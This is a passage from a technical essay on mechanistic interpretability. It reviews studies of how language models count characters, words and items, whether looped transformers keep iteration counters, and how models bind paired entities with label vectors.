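Two experiments show that the model uses the count. When Gurnee and colleagues set the six dimensions to zero in one early layer, the model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also replaced the count of 42 in the "aluminum" example with other values. If **μ**<sub>*c*</sub> is the average activation at count *c*, the new activation is

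**a** − **μ**<sub>42</sub> + **μ**<sub>*c*</sub>.

They made this change at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers. This altered whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions. Similar experiments on the count of characters remaining, which needs only two dimensions, also changed the prediction.

A third test altered only the text. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, also respond to "@@", a marker used in lists of code changes. The model had predicted a line break in the "aluminum" text with a probability of 0.79, but inserting "@@" without changing the length of the line disrupted this prediction. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 character pairs, most of which had only a moderate effect. The few that disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and many of these also drew the heads away from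 the previous line break.

This is stronger evidence than Karpathy and colleagues had for the line-length cell in their recurrent network, which they identified only by colouring text, but the variable is of the same kind. Gurnee and colleagues write that quantities such as the character count are "not explicit" in the model's input or output, meaning that the tokens don't come with character counts attached. The count can still be described briefly in terms of the input, as "characters since the last line break", and a program could check it against the text.

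This interpretation was hard to find even with the latents available. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks but could not tell them apart by looking at the text that activated them. The differences became clear only on their artificially wrapped text. A latent that makes no sense on a dashboard may therefore be a token counter.

### Counting down in Llama

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar mechanism in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They gave it requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". When the requested length was 10 words or fewer, nearly all its sentences had exactly the right length. At 24 words, the median error was less than 4 words.

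The researchers used activation patching to find where the model stores the target length. Suppose one request asks for 10 words and another for 6, both ending in "telescope", and the model begins both sentences with the same five words. The next word should be "telescope" in the shorter sentence but not in the longer one. The researchers stopped the longer sentence after those five words. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at "-word", the token after the number in the request, with those from the shorter request. If the activations from the shorter request carry the target length, the model should now write "telescope".

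The replacement greatly raised the score of "telescope" when made between about layer 4 and layer 18, but had almost no effect in later layers. The model must therefore copy the target length from "-word" to later tokens by layer 18.

Dunefsky and colleagues then looked for heads in layer 18 that take information from "-word". Only three took a noticeable amount. Head 28 is most active fairly early in the sentence, head 24 from the middle onwards, and head 30 just before the end. For sentences of different lengths, their combined output rises smoothly and is largest right before the target length. The evidence for these heads is correlational because it rests on the size of their output, whereas the evidence for the target length comes from an intervention.

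The model also counts down to the end of strings whose length it has to infer. If a text contains two random strings of the same length, the model predicts that a third will be equally long. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this with base64 strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters between backticks. They replaced the activations at the closing backticks with those from a text whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length, almost as accurately as when it was given the shorter strings.

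The key that the three heads read for a given length of DNA sequence was most similar to the key for one particular length of base64 string, and likewise for the lengths in requests like "Write a 10-word sentence". The matching lengths were in a nearly constant ratio for each pair of text types, with *r*² between 0.93 and 0.97. This suggests that the model stores stated and inferred lengths in much the same way, although the comparison involved no intervention. The target length and the current position also lie on curves, which the heads align as in Haiku, and the same ringing occurs.

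To find other uses of the mechanism, Dunefsky and colleagues built probes from the output of layer 18's attention block and ran them on 10,000 samples of general text and 5,000 chatbot conversations. The probes responded strongly near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, SHA-256 hashes (which have 64 characters), cells in text tables and rows of coin tosses. They also responded strongly in haikus and rounded numbers. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show what share of the strong responses comes from counting down.

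### A count of tokens not yet written

Llama's countdown can be read as describing either the input or the output. "Four words left" follows from the target length and the words written so far, both of which are in the text. It also describes what the model will write, like the automaton state "two *b*'s still needed". But writing four words takes several forward passes, and in any one pass the countdown can only affect the scores for the next token, for instance by making the sentence more likely to end.

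Models also estimate how much of a response remains when nobody has set a target length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict the number of tokens remaining. Its estimate normally fell by 0.7 with each token, but rose by more than 70 on average after the word "Wait", which models use to take back what they have just written. Adding the probe's direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B made its answers to school maths problems longer, and subtracting it made them shorter.

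This variable estimates how many tokens are still to come, and the model can revise the estimate. It has a short description in terms of the output, such as "about 200 tokens to go". Its description in terms of the input may be very long, because the number of remaining tokens depends on how much of the problem the model has left to solve. Of the variables in this section, it comes closest to having no short description in terms of the input. The steering result does not establish that the direction represents length itself, because the direction could instead make the model more hesitant or more thorough, which would also lengthen its answers.

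"Tokens remaining" resembles a loop counter that runs from *n* down to 0, except that each step produces a token, which the model reads in its next forward pass.

### Counts that do not reach the answer

Several studies found models that answer a counting question wrongly even though their activations contain the right count. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) used sentences for models to complete, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested whether models can count how often "apple" occurs in a list that consists only of that word. The main task in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) was to count the animals of one kind in a passage. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) used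 lists of 3 to 15 items. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on long rows of identical items and examined the internals of six of them.

All of them trained linear probes to read the count from the activations:

| Source | Models probed | Count read by the probe | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters | Over 80% correct in most layers | Mostly close to the chance level of 33% |
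| Venkatesh | Llama-3.2-1B, among others | *R*² above 0.99 | "8" for lists of 8 to 15 words |
| Garcia | Qwen3-8B, among others | *R*² up to 0.997 | 7.2% correct in the main test |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | Seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters | 85–96% correct on lists that the model gets wrong | 30–89% correct |
| Dai and Fan | Six models with 20 to 120 billion parameters | 69–96% correct in early layers | Exact up to a limit (median of 50 items across all tested models) |

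*RepProbe (2026)* reports the same pattern for models that watch videos and count repeated actions. The probe reads the same vector that the model uses to produce its answer, yet the probe's count is more accurate than the model's answer.

The studies explain the models' counting errors differently. Datta and colleagues attribute them to the last layers. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step, converting a vector into token scores, to vectors from earlier layers. On questions that the models got wrong, the final layer moved probability from the right count towards the model's habitual answer. The shift was about 30 per cent for one Qwen model and 7 per cent for one Llama model. But some of the information had disappeared before that. In the Qwen model, probes were over 90 per cent accurate on single tokens in the early layers, over 80 per cent at the end of the word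 and below 80 per cent at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

Venkatesh also locates the failure late in the network. According to the logit lens, the leading number in Llama-3.2-1B changes from 12 to 8 in the feed-forward block of layer 14. Venkatesh concludes that this block overwrites the correct count with a fixed wrong answer. The evidence from the 1B model does not fully support this conclusion, because the leading number on entry was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words tested, so it was usually wrong already. Removing the block did not correct the answers either. The model still answered 8 for ten apples, and it answered 16 for 12 or 15 apples. In the 3B model, replacing the output of a late block with an average brought the answer for ten apples closer, from 14 to 11.

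Another weakness of Venkatesh's probes is that they would have scored just as well by reading the length of the prompt. The 13 lists of repeated words differed only in how often the word occurred, so a higher count meant a longer prompt. Dai and Fan avoided this problem by mixing the items to be counted with others. In the six models they studied, the count and the total length could be read along nearly perpendicular directions. Yet the models gave the right count only 10 to 48 per cent of the time.

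Garcia looks for the fault in the output step. A token's score is the dot product of the final vector with a row of weights for that token. The directions that encode the count were almost perpendicular to the rows for the digits, with absolute cosines of at most 0.032. Garcia takes this to mean that the model encodes the count but cannot output it. But in a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016, so almost any internal variable would be almost perpendicular to the digit rows unless the model was about to output it.

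Garcia's attempts to repair the model support this more cautious interpretation. Retraining only the rows for nine digits raised accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 per cent when the model had to choose among those digits, but accuracy was 0 per cent when it could write freely. Retraining a small set of attention weights raised accuracy in free writing to 83.1 per cent. After this repair, the count direction in an early layer was still nearly perpendicular to the digit rows, so the angle alone does not seem to prevent the model from counting.

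Counting errors in different models may have no common cause. Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same lists and found that they made different kinds of errors. Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5 per cent of lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12. Llama-3.1-70B tended to undercount. Partly reversing the output of a late feed-forward block corrected 20 to 25 per cent of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5 per cent in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of error. Even in Qwen2.5-32B, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. When three of the models wrote out the items before answering, the errors almost disappeared.

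### Why a readable count may go unused

Dai and Fan ran the clearest test of whether a model uses a count that a probe can read from its activations. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, they changed the count along the probe's direction. The answer stayed the same in essentially every case, in all six models. When they instead copied the whole final-layer vector from a prompt with a different count, the model produced the start of that prompt's answer, even if they reset the probe's direction to its old value. The answer must therefore depend on other directions at this token. Those directions also carry the answer when the model only repeats a number from the text.

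When Dai and Fan instead shifted the count at the positions of all the items, from the middle layers onwards, the answer changed in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of the shift. They also replaced the activations of the last 8 to 12 items with those from another sequence and then let the row continue. With gpt-oss-20b, the final answer was exactly what the other sequence's count implied in 10 of 13 cases. The larger gpt-oss-120b gave the implied answer in 7 of its 18 cases, and gemma-4-26b did so in 9 out of 20. At least some of these models use a running count, but not the copy that a probe finds at the end of the prompt.

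A probe can find any quantity that a weighted sum of the activations predicts, even if no later layer computes a similar sum. The information may be left over from earlier processing, as with the target length at Llama's "-word" token after layer 18. The probe may also be detecting something else that rises with the count, such as prompt length. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), which decodes running and final counts from a model's activations on long texts, also warns that decoding a count does not establish that the model uses it.

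The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model doesn't use a count because editing it has no effect. Haiku's character count lies on a curve, yet a linear probe predicts it with an *R*² of 0.985. Moving the activations along the probe's straight line would take them off the curve, into states that later layers may not treat as counts. The models that fail at counting may have curved counts too. Ait Hou and colleagues trained probes on lists of 3 to 10 items and applied them to lists of 11 to 15. The probes predicted about 9.9 for all of them, as might happen if the curve turns away from the line beyond 10. Nobody has tested this explanation on those models. If it is right, that would be a reason to swap in values that the model actually produces, as in the experiments on Haiku and Llama, rather than edit along a probe's direction.

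### From counting tokens to counting steps

All these variables count something in the input or output: characters, words, letters, list items, or the tokens of a response that the model has yet to write. They belong with the "*n*th item in a list" feature that Smith exempted from his argument, so they are not examples of the purely internal variables he had in mind.

The way Haiku breaks lines makes iteration counters somewhat more plausible. Haiku stores a number, compares it with the line width, and breaks the line when too little room remains. The modulo-7 program similarly has to store a number, compare it with *n*, and stop when the two are equal. The format of a transformer's activations therefore doesn't prevent it from performing a loop's stopping test.

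These examples do not include a count that changes as the computation moves through the layers. At a given token, Haiku's character count refers to the same number in every layer, and later layers only make it more precise. Five heads in the first layer estimate it with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers with 0.97. Each head makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the line break and the average token length of about four characters, then corrects it for unusually long or short tokens, so the heads do not reach the count by repeatedly adding one. The running count that Dai and Fan transplanted is closer to a loop counter, since the model continues from whatever value is inserted, but each step of that count is an item in the text.

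The interventions in these studies could not have revealed an iteration counter, because they replaced activations with values from the same layer, where a count of completed steps would normally be the same. To find one, researchers would have to move activations between layers in a model that repeats the same operation within a single forward pass.

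## Whether a single forward pass keeps an iteration counter

Smith's argument needs a variable for "apply this function *n* times" inside one forward pass. An ordinary transformer may have no use for such a variable, because its layers already run in a fixed order. Suppose a transformer solves the modulo-7 problem with one multiplication per layer, for *n* up to 5. Its layers would amount to this program:

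```
v = x
if n >= 1: v = (3 * v) mod 7    # layer 1
if n >= 2: v = (3 * v) mod 7    # layer 2
if n >= 3: v = (3 * v) mod 7    # layer 3
if n >= 4: v = (3 * v) mod 7    # layer 4
if n >= 5: v = (3 * v) mod 7    # layer 5
output v
```

Programmers call this unrolling a loop. It replaces the counter *i* with the numbers 1 to 5, which are part of the layers' weights. The number of multiplications before layer 3 is fixed by the layer's position, so the network doesn't need to compute it. Even if the network did store the number of completed steps, that number would be the same for every input at a given layer, so it would add no variation to the activations used to train an SAE there.

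The network could also store the number of steps left, *m*, which starts at *n* and goes down by one at each layer until it reaches 0. Unlike the number of completed steps, *m* differs between inputs at the same layer. But it is still a simple function of the input at any given layer. After layer 2, for example, it is *n* − 2, or 0 if *n* is smaller than 2. Swapping values between inputs at the same layer therefore could not distinguish *m* from *n*, and an experimenter would have to move the value between layers of a single run. With *n* = 5, replacing the value after layer 2 with the value from after layer 4 changes nothing if the network stores *n*, but removes two multiplications if it stores *m*. This test assumes that both layers represent the number in the same way, and there is no particular reason to expect that of separately trained layers.

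### Shortcuts in ordinary transformers

A transformer may not work through the steps one at a time. In 2022, Liu and co-authors showed that transformers can simulate a finite-state machine with far fewer layers than the machine takes steps. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for such shortcuts in language models they trained to predict where each object in a set ends up after a series of rearrangements.

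They found two methods. One, called an *associative scan*, resembles the construction of Liu and co-authors. It works because grouping the rearrangements differently doesn't change the result, as long as their order stays the same. With eight rearrangements, a network can combine neighbours into four pairs, then two groups of four, then one group of eight, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps. The other method first works out whether the rearrangements amount to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out some of the final orders, and then uses a scan to find the right one.

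A scan does not need to count the rearrangements done so far. Each of its variables holds the combined effect of a stretch of the input, such as rearrangements 5 to 8, and so corresponds to something in the input.

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, chose a task in which each step depends on the one before. Each prompt lists, in shuffled order, which node follows which in a closed ring of 16 numbered nodes. The model must then name the node reached from a given start after *H* hops. In their example, the start is node 3 and *H* is 4, so the path runs through 11, 6 and 2 and ends at 9. Since every node on the path is known, they could train probes to find the layer at which each one becomes readable.

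An ordinary transformer with 32 layers solved this task in four of five training runs, but only at a reduced learning rate. On four-hop questions, a linear probe could not detect any node beyond the start in the first 25 layers. All three intermediate nodes and the answer became detectable between layers 26 and 30. The model may take its hops in quick succession in those layers, or it may have prepared the answer earlier in a form that the probe cannot detect. Either way, it doesn't spread the hops over its layers as the unrolled program does.

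### Models that repeat the same layers

A looped model applies one block of layers several times within a forward pass. If *f* is the block and **h**ₜ stands for all the activations after loop *t*, then

**h**ₜ = *f*(**h**ₜ₋₁).

The weights are the same in every loop, so they cannot contain the step number. For the block to do something in the fifth loop that it did not do in the fourth, such as stop, the activations it receives must differ between the two loops, so an iteration counter could be useful.

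Sesodia and colleagues trained a four-layer block that runs eight times, giving it the same depth as the 32-layer transformer with an eighth of the parameters. It solved the ring task in all five runs, at both the reduced learning rate and a higher one at which the ordinary transformer always failed. On four-hop questions, the nodes became readable one after another, and the answer appeared by the end of the fourth loop.

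Another design, with two layers and 16 loops, seems to stop at the right moment. On eight-hop questions, two of the three runs examined took about one hop per loop and reached the answer by loop 12, and no further node became readable in the remaining loops. The model also follows the ring forward when a shorter route exists. On a 12-hop question, it visited each node in turn, although four hops backwards lead to the same node.

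The block needs some signal that the walk is over. In these models the signal could be the loop number, because the researchers add a learned vector specific to each loop before that loop runs. This vector is an iteration counter, since it marks the computation's own steps and describes nothing in the prompt or the answer, but the researchers built it in. When they left it out, three of four training runs still solved the task. Those models must get the signal from somewhere else, perhaps from a count of hops taken or left. The researchers probed for nodes and not for a count, so the results don't show whether the models keep one.

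The interventions also don't show whether the model keeps a counter. Sesodia and colleagues copied the activations at the answer position from one prompt into another with the same ring but a different start. In two of three runs, a copy made after the second loop or later always produced the first prompt's answer, so the model uses these activations. But both prompts asked for the same number of hops, and each copy went into the same loop it came from, so any count would have stayed the same.

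### Supplying the loop number

If looped models already kept an accurate count of their loops, giving them the loop number as an input should make little difference. The results are mixed. *LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) compares language models that run a three-layer block eight times. On a large collection of English text, perplexity (lower is better) was 10.91 without the loop number and 10.38 with it. An ordinary 24-layer transformer, which needs the same computation but has about eight times as many parameters, reached 9.49.

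The improvement suggests that the plain looped model lacked this information or could not use it well. This evidence is weak because the loop number enters through extra components that rescale the activations in each loop, and these could help for other reasons. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), with or without a learned vector for each loop, accuracy levelled off at about two loops on familiar kinds of problem and kept improving up to about 36 on unfamiliar ones.

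In preliminary tests for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) found that models whose block received the step number failed when run for more loops than in training. They therefore left the step number out of their main model, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn.

### States that settle, orbit or drift

The best-known suggestion that a looped model might count its loops comes from work on Huginn. The model's central block of four layers starts from random noise, receives the prompt again in every loop, and ran for about 32 loops on average in training. Geiping and colleagues followed the activations at single tokens over many loops and plotted them along the six directions in which they varied most. At many tokens, the activations settled on a fixed value. At others they orbited, for instance at the "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg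 omelette. At a few they drifted steadily in one direction. The researchers call these tokens "sliders" and write that the model could use the drift to count loops.

That remark is based on a handful of plots, and it seems not to have been tested since. A probe could read the loop number from a steady drift, but the block might not use the drift, just as the modulo-7 program doesn't use its second counter. Huginn also has little obvious need for a count, because the block never has to end the loop itself. The software around the model sets the number of loops, which is random during training.

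In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) checked how common such drifts are. They ran four looped models on 256 school maths problems and measured how far the activations in each loop were from those in loop 128. The distance quickly fell to almost zero in Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one. The vast majority of tokens settled, and orbits and sliders were rare. In the fourth model, Ouro-1.4B, the activations kept drifting.

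The three models that settle receive the prompt again in every loop, whereas Ouro receives it only at the start. Blayney and colleagues tested this difference on untrained networks. Most designs settled when they received the prompt in every loop, and none settled otherwise. Ouro's arrangement of layers stayed unstable even when the prompt was repeated.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) applies a looser criterion to eight models. It counts a token as settled if its last steps are less than a quarter as large as its first ones. In the models that receive the prompt repeatedly, 98 to 100 per cent of tokens settled. Only 10 to 19 per cent did in Ouro-1.4B, but 93 to 96 per cent did in the larger Ouro-2.6B, so strong drift is unusual even within the Ouro family.

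### Why a settled state cannot count

If the activations no longer change from one loop to the next, then **h**ₜ₊₁ = **h**ₜ. Any quantity *g* that a network could compute from them then satisfies

*g*(**h**ₜ₊₁) = *g*(**h**ₜ),

so it cannot go up by one. This holds for every possible code, including codes that no probe would find, because *g* can be any function. It also holds if the count sits at another token, since **h** includes the activations at all positions.

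Real models only come close to this point. If *L* is the greatest rate at which *g* can change as the activations change, then

|*g*(**h**ₜ₊₁) − *g*(**h**ₜ)| ≤ *L* ‖**h**ₜ₊₁ − **h**ₜ‖.

If *g* rises by 1 when the activations move by only 0.01, *L* must be at least 100. A network that read its count this way would magnify every small disturbance in the same direction a hundredfold, and smaller steps would increase the magnification.

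The activations may still change from layer to layer inside the block. Suppose the block has two layers, *B*₁ and *B*₂, and its output has settled at **h**, so that *B*₂(*B*₁(**h**)) = **h**. The activations between the two layers are **k** = *B*₁(**h**), and one more loop gives *B*₁(*B*₂(**k**)) = *B*₁(**h**) = **k**, so they have settled too, at a different value. Blayney and colleagues prove this for any number of layers and call the result a cyclic fixed point. Once settled, the activations indicate which layer of the block has just run, but not which loop it is.

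Part of their analysis also indicates how a counter would fade before the model settles completely. In some looped models, one can write the update as

**x**ₜ₊₁ = *A***x**ₜ + *B***e** + (a nonlinear part),

where **e** is the embedded prompt. If all the eigenvalues of *A* are smaller than 1 in size, the linear part gradually forgets earlier states. The largest was 0.48 in the converted Llama. Imagine a counter that keeps 0.48 of its old value in each loop and adds 1:

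| Loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect counter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Counter that keeps 0.48 | 1 | 1.48 | 1.71 | 1.82 | 1.87 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

The first few loops are easy to tell apart, but the later ones are nearly indistinguishable. The nonlinear part could in principle make up for this loss, so the example illustrates the effect but does not measure it in the Llama model.

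A perfect counter would need to keep all of its old value. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number replaces *A*. When that number was 1, the activations kept growing, and the model's predictions got worse once it ran for more than the 16 loops it had seen in training. With 0.25, the predictions stayed stable. Keeping all of the old value would help with exact counting, but it therefore makes these models harder to run for more loops than in training.

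None of this rules out a counter in the early loops. According to Olszowiec and colleagues, Huginn needs 8 to 11 loops before 90 per cent of its top choices for the next token are final. It could keep a count during those loops and lose it afterwards. Ouro-1.4B, which doesn't settle, could keep a count for longer.

### A four-state cycle and a "loop step counter"

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports two patterns that look like counting. The first comes from a small looped model that computes whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. For a string of *n* bits, the software runs the model's block repeatedly and reads the answer after loop *n*. The model was trained on strings of up to 21 bits and gave the right answer for every 40-bit test string.

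On the string 0101…, the activations at the answer position went through four states in turn and then started again. After four loops they were nearly back where they had been, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. This could be a counter that goes from 0 to 3 and starts over. But the string itself produces the same rhythm if the model takes in one bit per loop:

| Bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
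|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s so far | even | odd | odd | even | even | odd | odd | even |

The current bit and the running answer together form four combinations, which also repeat every four steps.

Another result from the same experiment favours this second explanation. Kaissis and colleagues replaced the model's output step with a simple rule that finds the nearest of the four states and looks up its answer. They set up the rule using only alternating strings, but it was right on about 93 per cent of the ordinary 40-bit test strings. If the states recorded only the loop number, all 40-bit strings would end in the same state, and the rule would be right about half the time. The states must therefore depend on the bits, which makes them more like the running value *v* than the counter *i*.

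The other pattern comes from a looped chat model with 328 million parameters. Kaissis and colleagues estimated how much the training examples influence each loop's contribution to an answer. Whether they ran the model for 2 loops or 16, nearly all the influence fell on the last few, and the final loop usually accounted for at least half of it. They suggest that the model contains a "loop step counter" and tracks which four loops are the last, but they leave testing this to future work.

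A strong objection to this reading is that the model receives no information about how many loops the software will run. If it starts from the same state, its activations after loop 4 are identical whether it stops there or continues to loop 16, so they cannot mark loop 4 as one of the last. A model whose state settles over successive loops would also produce the pattern without a counter. For example, if each new loop halves the effect of the earlier ones, the final loop has about 50 per cent of the influence and the last four have about 94 per cent.

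### Learning when to stop

Some looped models do help to decide when the loop ends, as the modulo-7 program does. They have an *exit gate*, a small component that reads the activations after each loop and gives a probability *e*ₜ of stopping there. The probability that the model gets as far as loop *t* and then stops is

*q*ₜ = *e*ₜ(1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)…(1 − *e*ₜ₋₁).

The software combines these values into a cumulative probability of stopping and ends the loop when it passes a threshold. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in the first three loops, the cumulative probabilities are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.96, so with a threshold of 0.9 the model stops after the third. The cumulative probability is itself an internal variable, but the software stores it outside the network's activations.

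Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, tested whether models need such a gate. They trained a four-layer block with up to six loops on arithmetic modulo 23, using expressions with up to ten operations. Depending on how they were trained, models with a simple learned gate needed an average of 2.8 or 4.5 loops to reach 95 per cent accuracy, and only those that needed 4.5 reached 98 per cent. A model without a gate reached 98 per cent with an average of 1.5 loops. The researchers trained it to produce an answer after every loop, giving the early loops more weight. After training, they stopped it as soon as its best answer was far enough ahead of the second best.

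This stopping rule uses the model's confidence in its answer, which can be read from the output. The model stayed uncertain for more loops on longer expressions, so the rule gave them more time without counting operations. Counting loops would not have given the number of operations, because the model handled up to ten operations in one or two loops.

Popescu and colleagues also compared Ouro's gate with simple rules of this kind, based either on confidence or on how much the activations still change. Across two model sizes and six benchmarks, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of twelve cases and used fewer loops in seven. The differences were mostly small. A looped model can therefore stop at a sensible point without counting its loops.

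Ouro's gate could still be using a count. Olszowiec and colleagues found that it fires 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the top choice for the next token becomes final. For most tokens, that choice is final in the first loop, so the gate tends to fire around the fourth or fifth loop, close to the four that Ouro always ran in training. A gate that read the loop number from the drifting activations would behave this way, but so might one that fires only at very high confidence.

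### Changing the count to see when the model stops

To decide between such explanations, researchers need to run the same experiment as in the modulo-7 program, changing only the count and recording whether the loop ends early or late. Sesodia and colleagues' ring task suits this experiment well if the model solves the task without the added loop vectors. The source and the target should be the same prompt at different loops, so that they differ only in how far the computation has progressed.

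Researchers could use distributed alignment search to look for the number of hops taken and swap it alone. In the example with start 3 and *H* = 4, suppose the model has taken two hops and is at node 6. A counter would lead to these answers:

| Number of hops set to | 1 | 2 (unchanged) | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hops still to come | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer | the node after 9 | 9 | 2 | 6 |

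The model with eight layers and four loops would help show what the variable counts. This model takes several hops in one loop, so the variable would rise by more than one per loop if it counted hops, and by one if it counted loops.

Sesodia and colleagues copied activations into a prompt with a different ring, expecting the model to take the first hops on the old ring and the rest on the new one. It did so in only one of five runs. In most of these models, the activations seem to hold more than the current node, so the number of hops may also be hard to change without disturbing something else.

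Ouro-1.4B allows a simpler version of this test, because its activations drift with each loop and it has an exit gate. Researchers could push the activations along the direction of drift by the distance they normally move in one loop. If the gate then fired one loop early while the model's confidence in its next token stayed the same, the drift would be working as a counter.

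## Internal labels and constants

No experiment has yet confirmed that a network learned to count its own steps within a forward pass. Two other kinds of variable might fit Smith's description better: labels that mark items in a text as belonging together, and constants that hardly change between inputs. Both occur in large trained models, and researchers have altered them to see what they do.

### Labels that tie two items together

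Suppose a language model reads "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome" and then has to say where Bob lives. It isn't enough for its activations to represent two people and two cities, because they would represent the same four items if Alice and Bob changed places. One solution is to attach a mark to each item, with the same mark on both members of a pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the city whose mark matches his:

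| | Alice | Paris | Bob | Rome | Answer for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original marks | ▲ | ▲ | ■ | ■ | Rome |
| Two other marks | ★ | ★ | ● | ● | Rome |
| Cities' marks exchanged | ▲ | ■ | ■ | ▲ | Paris |
| All marks exchanged | ■ | ■ | ▲ | ▲ | Rome |

A mark such as a triangle doesn't by itself describe Alice or Paris. Any two distinct marks would work, so consistently replacing them with another distinct pair leaves the output the same.

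Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, claimed that language models use such marks, which they called *binding IDs*. On their account, the activations at an item's token are the sum of a vector for the item and a vector for its label. For person *e* and place *a* in pair *k*, they are

*f*<sub>person</sub>(*e*) + *b*<sub>person</sub>(*k*) and *f*<sub>place</sub>(*a*) + *b*<sub>place</sub>(*k*).

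The two label vectors of a pair need not be identical, as long as the model can match them.

They tested this mostly on LLaMA-30b, with texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When they replaced the activations at "France" with the activations at the corresponding country in another text, the model gave the new country's capital for Alice and still answered "Bangkok" for Bob. The activations at each name or country therefore hold both that name or country and whatever links it to its match.

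To change only the labels, they estimated the difference between the label of the second pair and that of the first. They averaged the activations of second items minus those of first items over 500 samples, so that the items themselves cancelled out. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange the countries' labels. The results show how often the model's answer still agreed with the text, in per cent:

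| Labels exchanged | None | Countries | People | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the first person | 99 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Question about the second person | 100 | 3 | 1 | 99 |

The results follow the pattern in the table of marks. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, and accuracy stayed at 97 per cent or more. Exchanging the labels also affected further reasoning. LLaMA-65b had to work out a person's favourite colour from the colour that "the person living in Paris" likes. It answered 73 to 79 per cent of these questions correctly without an exchange, 24 to 28 per cent after one set of labels was exchanged, and 71 to 77 per cent after both sets were exchanged.

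A model can use labels other than the ones it normally assigns. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between the two pairs' labels and added vectors they built by combining known label differences. The model answered correctly when the new labels were far apart, even for combinations with negative coefficients, but guessed when they were close together. So almost any two labels work in real models, provided they are far enough apart and lie in the right subspace.

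Labels estimated from texts on one subject also work in texts on another. In texts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33 per cent, the model was right 88 per cent of the time with labels from the same kind of text, 80 per cent with labels from texts about food, and 71 per cent with labels from texts about coloured shapes. With labels from short biographies, it was right only 47 per cent of the time.

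In a multiple-choice task, another model appeared to bind without an intermediate label, storing each option's letter directly with the option's text.

### Whether the labels describe anything

Wattenberg and Viégas had binding IDs in mind when they wrote that some features might have no interpretation in terms of inputs, processing or outputs. They contrast an identifier, which only has to match another copy of itself, with a pointer, which refers to a place in the text and so has an obvious interpretation in terms of the input. They suggest that the identifiers for any given text could be effectively random as long as they are far apart. They call their arguments conjectural.

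"Processing" seems too strong, since matching two marks is a kind of processing and a role description can state it. The claim about inputs and outputs is more interesting, but Feng and Steinhardt's results count against random labels. If every text had its own random labels, the average of 500 label differences would be close to zero, and adding it would do nothing. Because adding it worked almost every time, the second pair must get roughly the same label in every text. The label can then be described in terms of the input as "belongs to the second pair".

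In one of their experiments, they changed the positions at which the activations appeared to the model, and exchanging the two people's positions hardly affected the answers. This result is compatible with this reading, because the model could assign the labels by order when it first reads the items. Moving the activations afterwards would then not change the labels.

Later work supports the interpretation that these labels mark order. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They found that the model gives each character, object and drink an *ordering ID*, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. The model places one copy of a label (the address) next to the information it may need later, and another (the pointer) at the token where it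 needs that information. An attention head then finds the address that matches the pointer. They call this matching process a *lookback*. Wattenberg and Viégas would call this "pointer" an identifier, because it works by matching.

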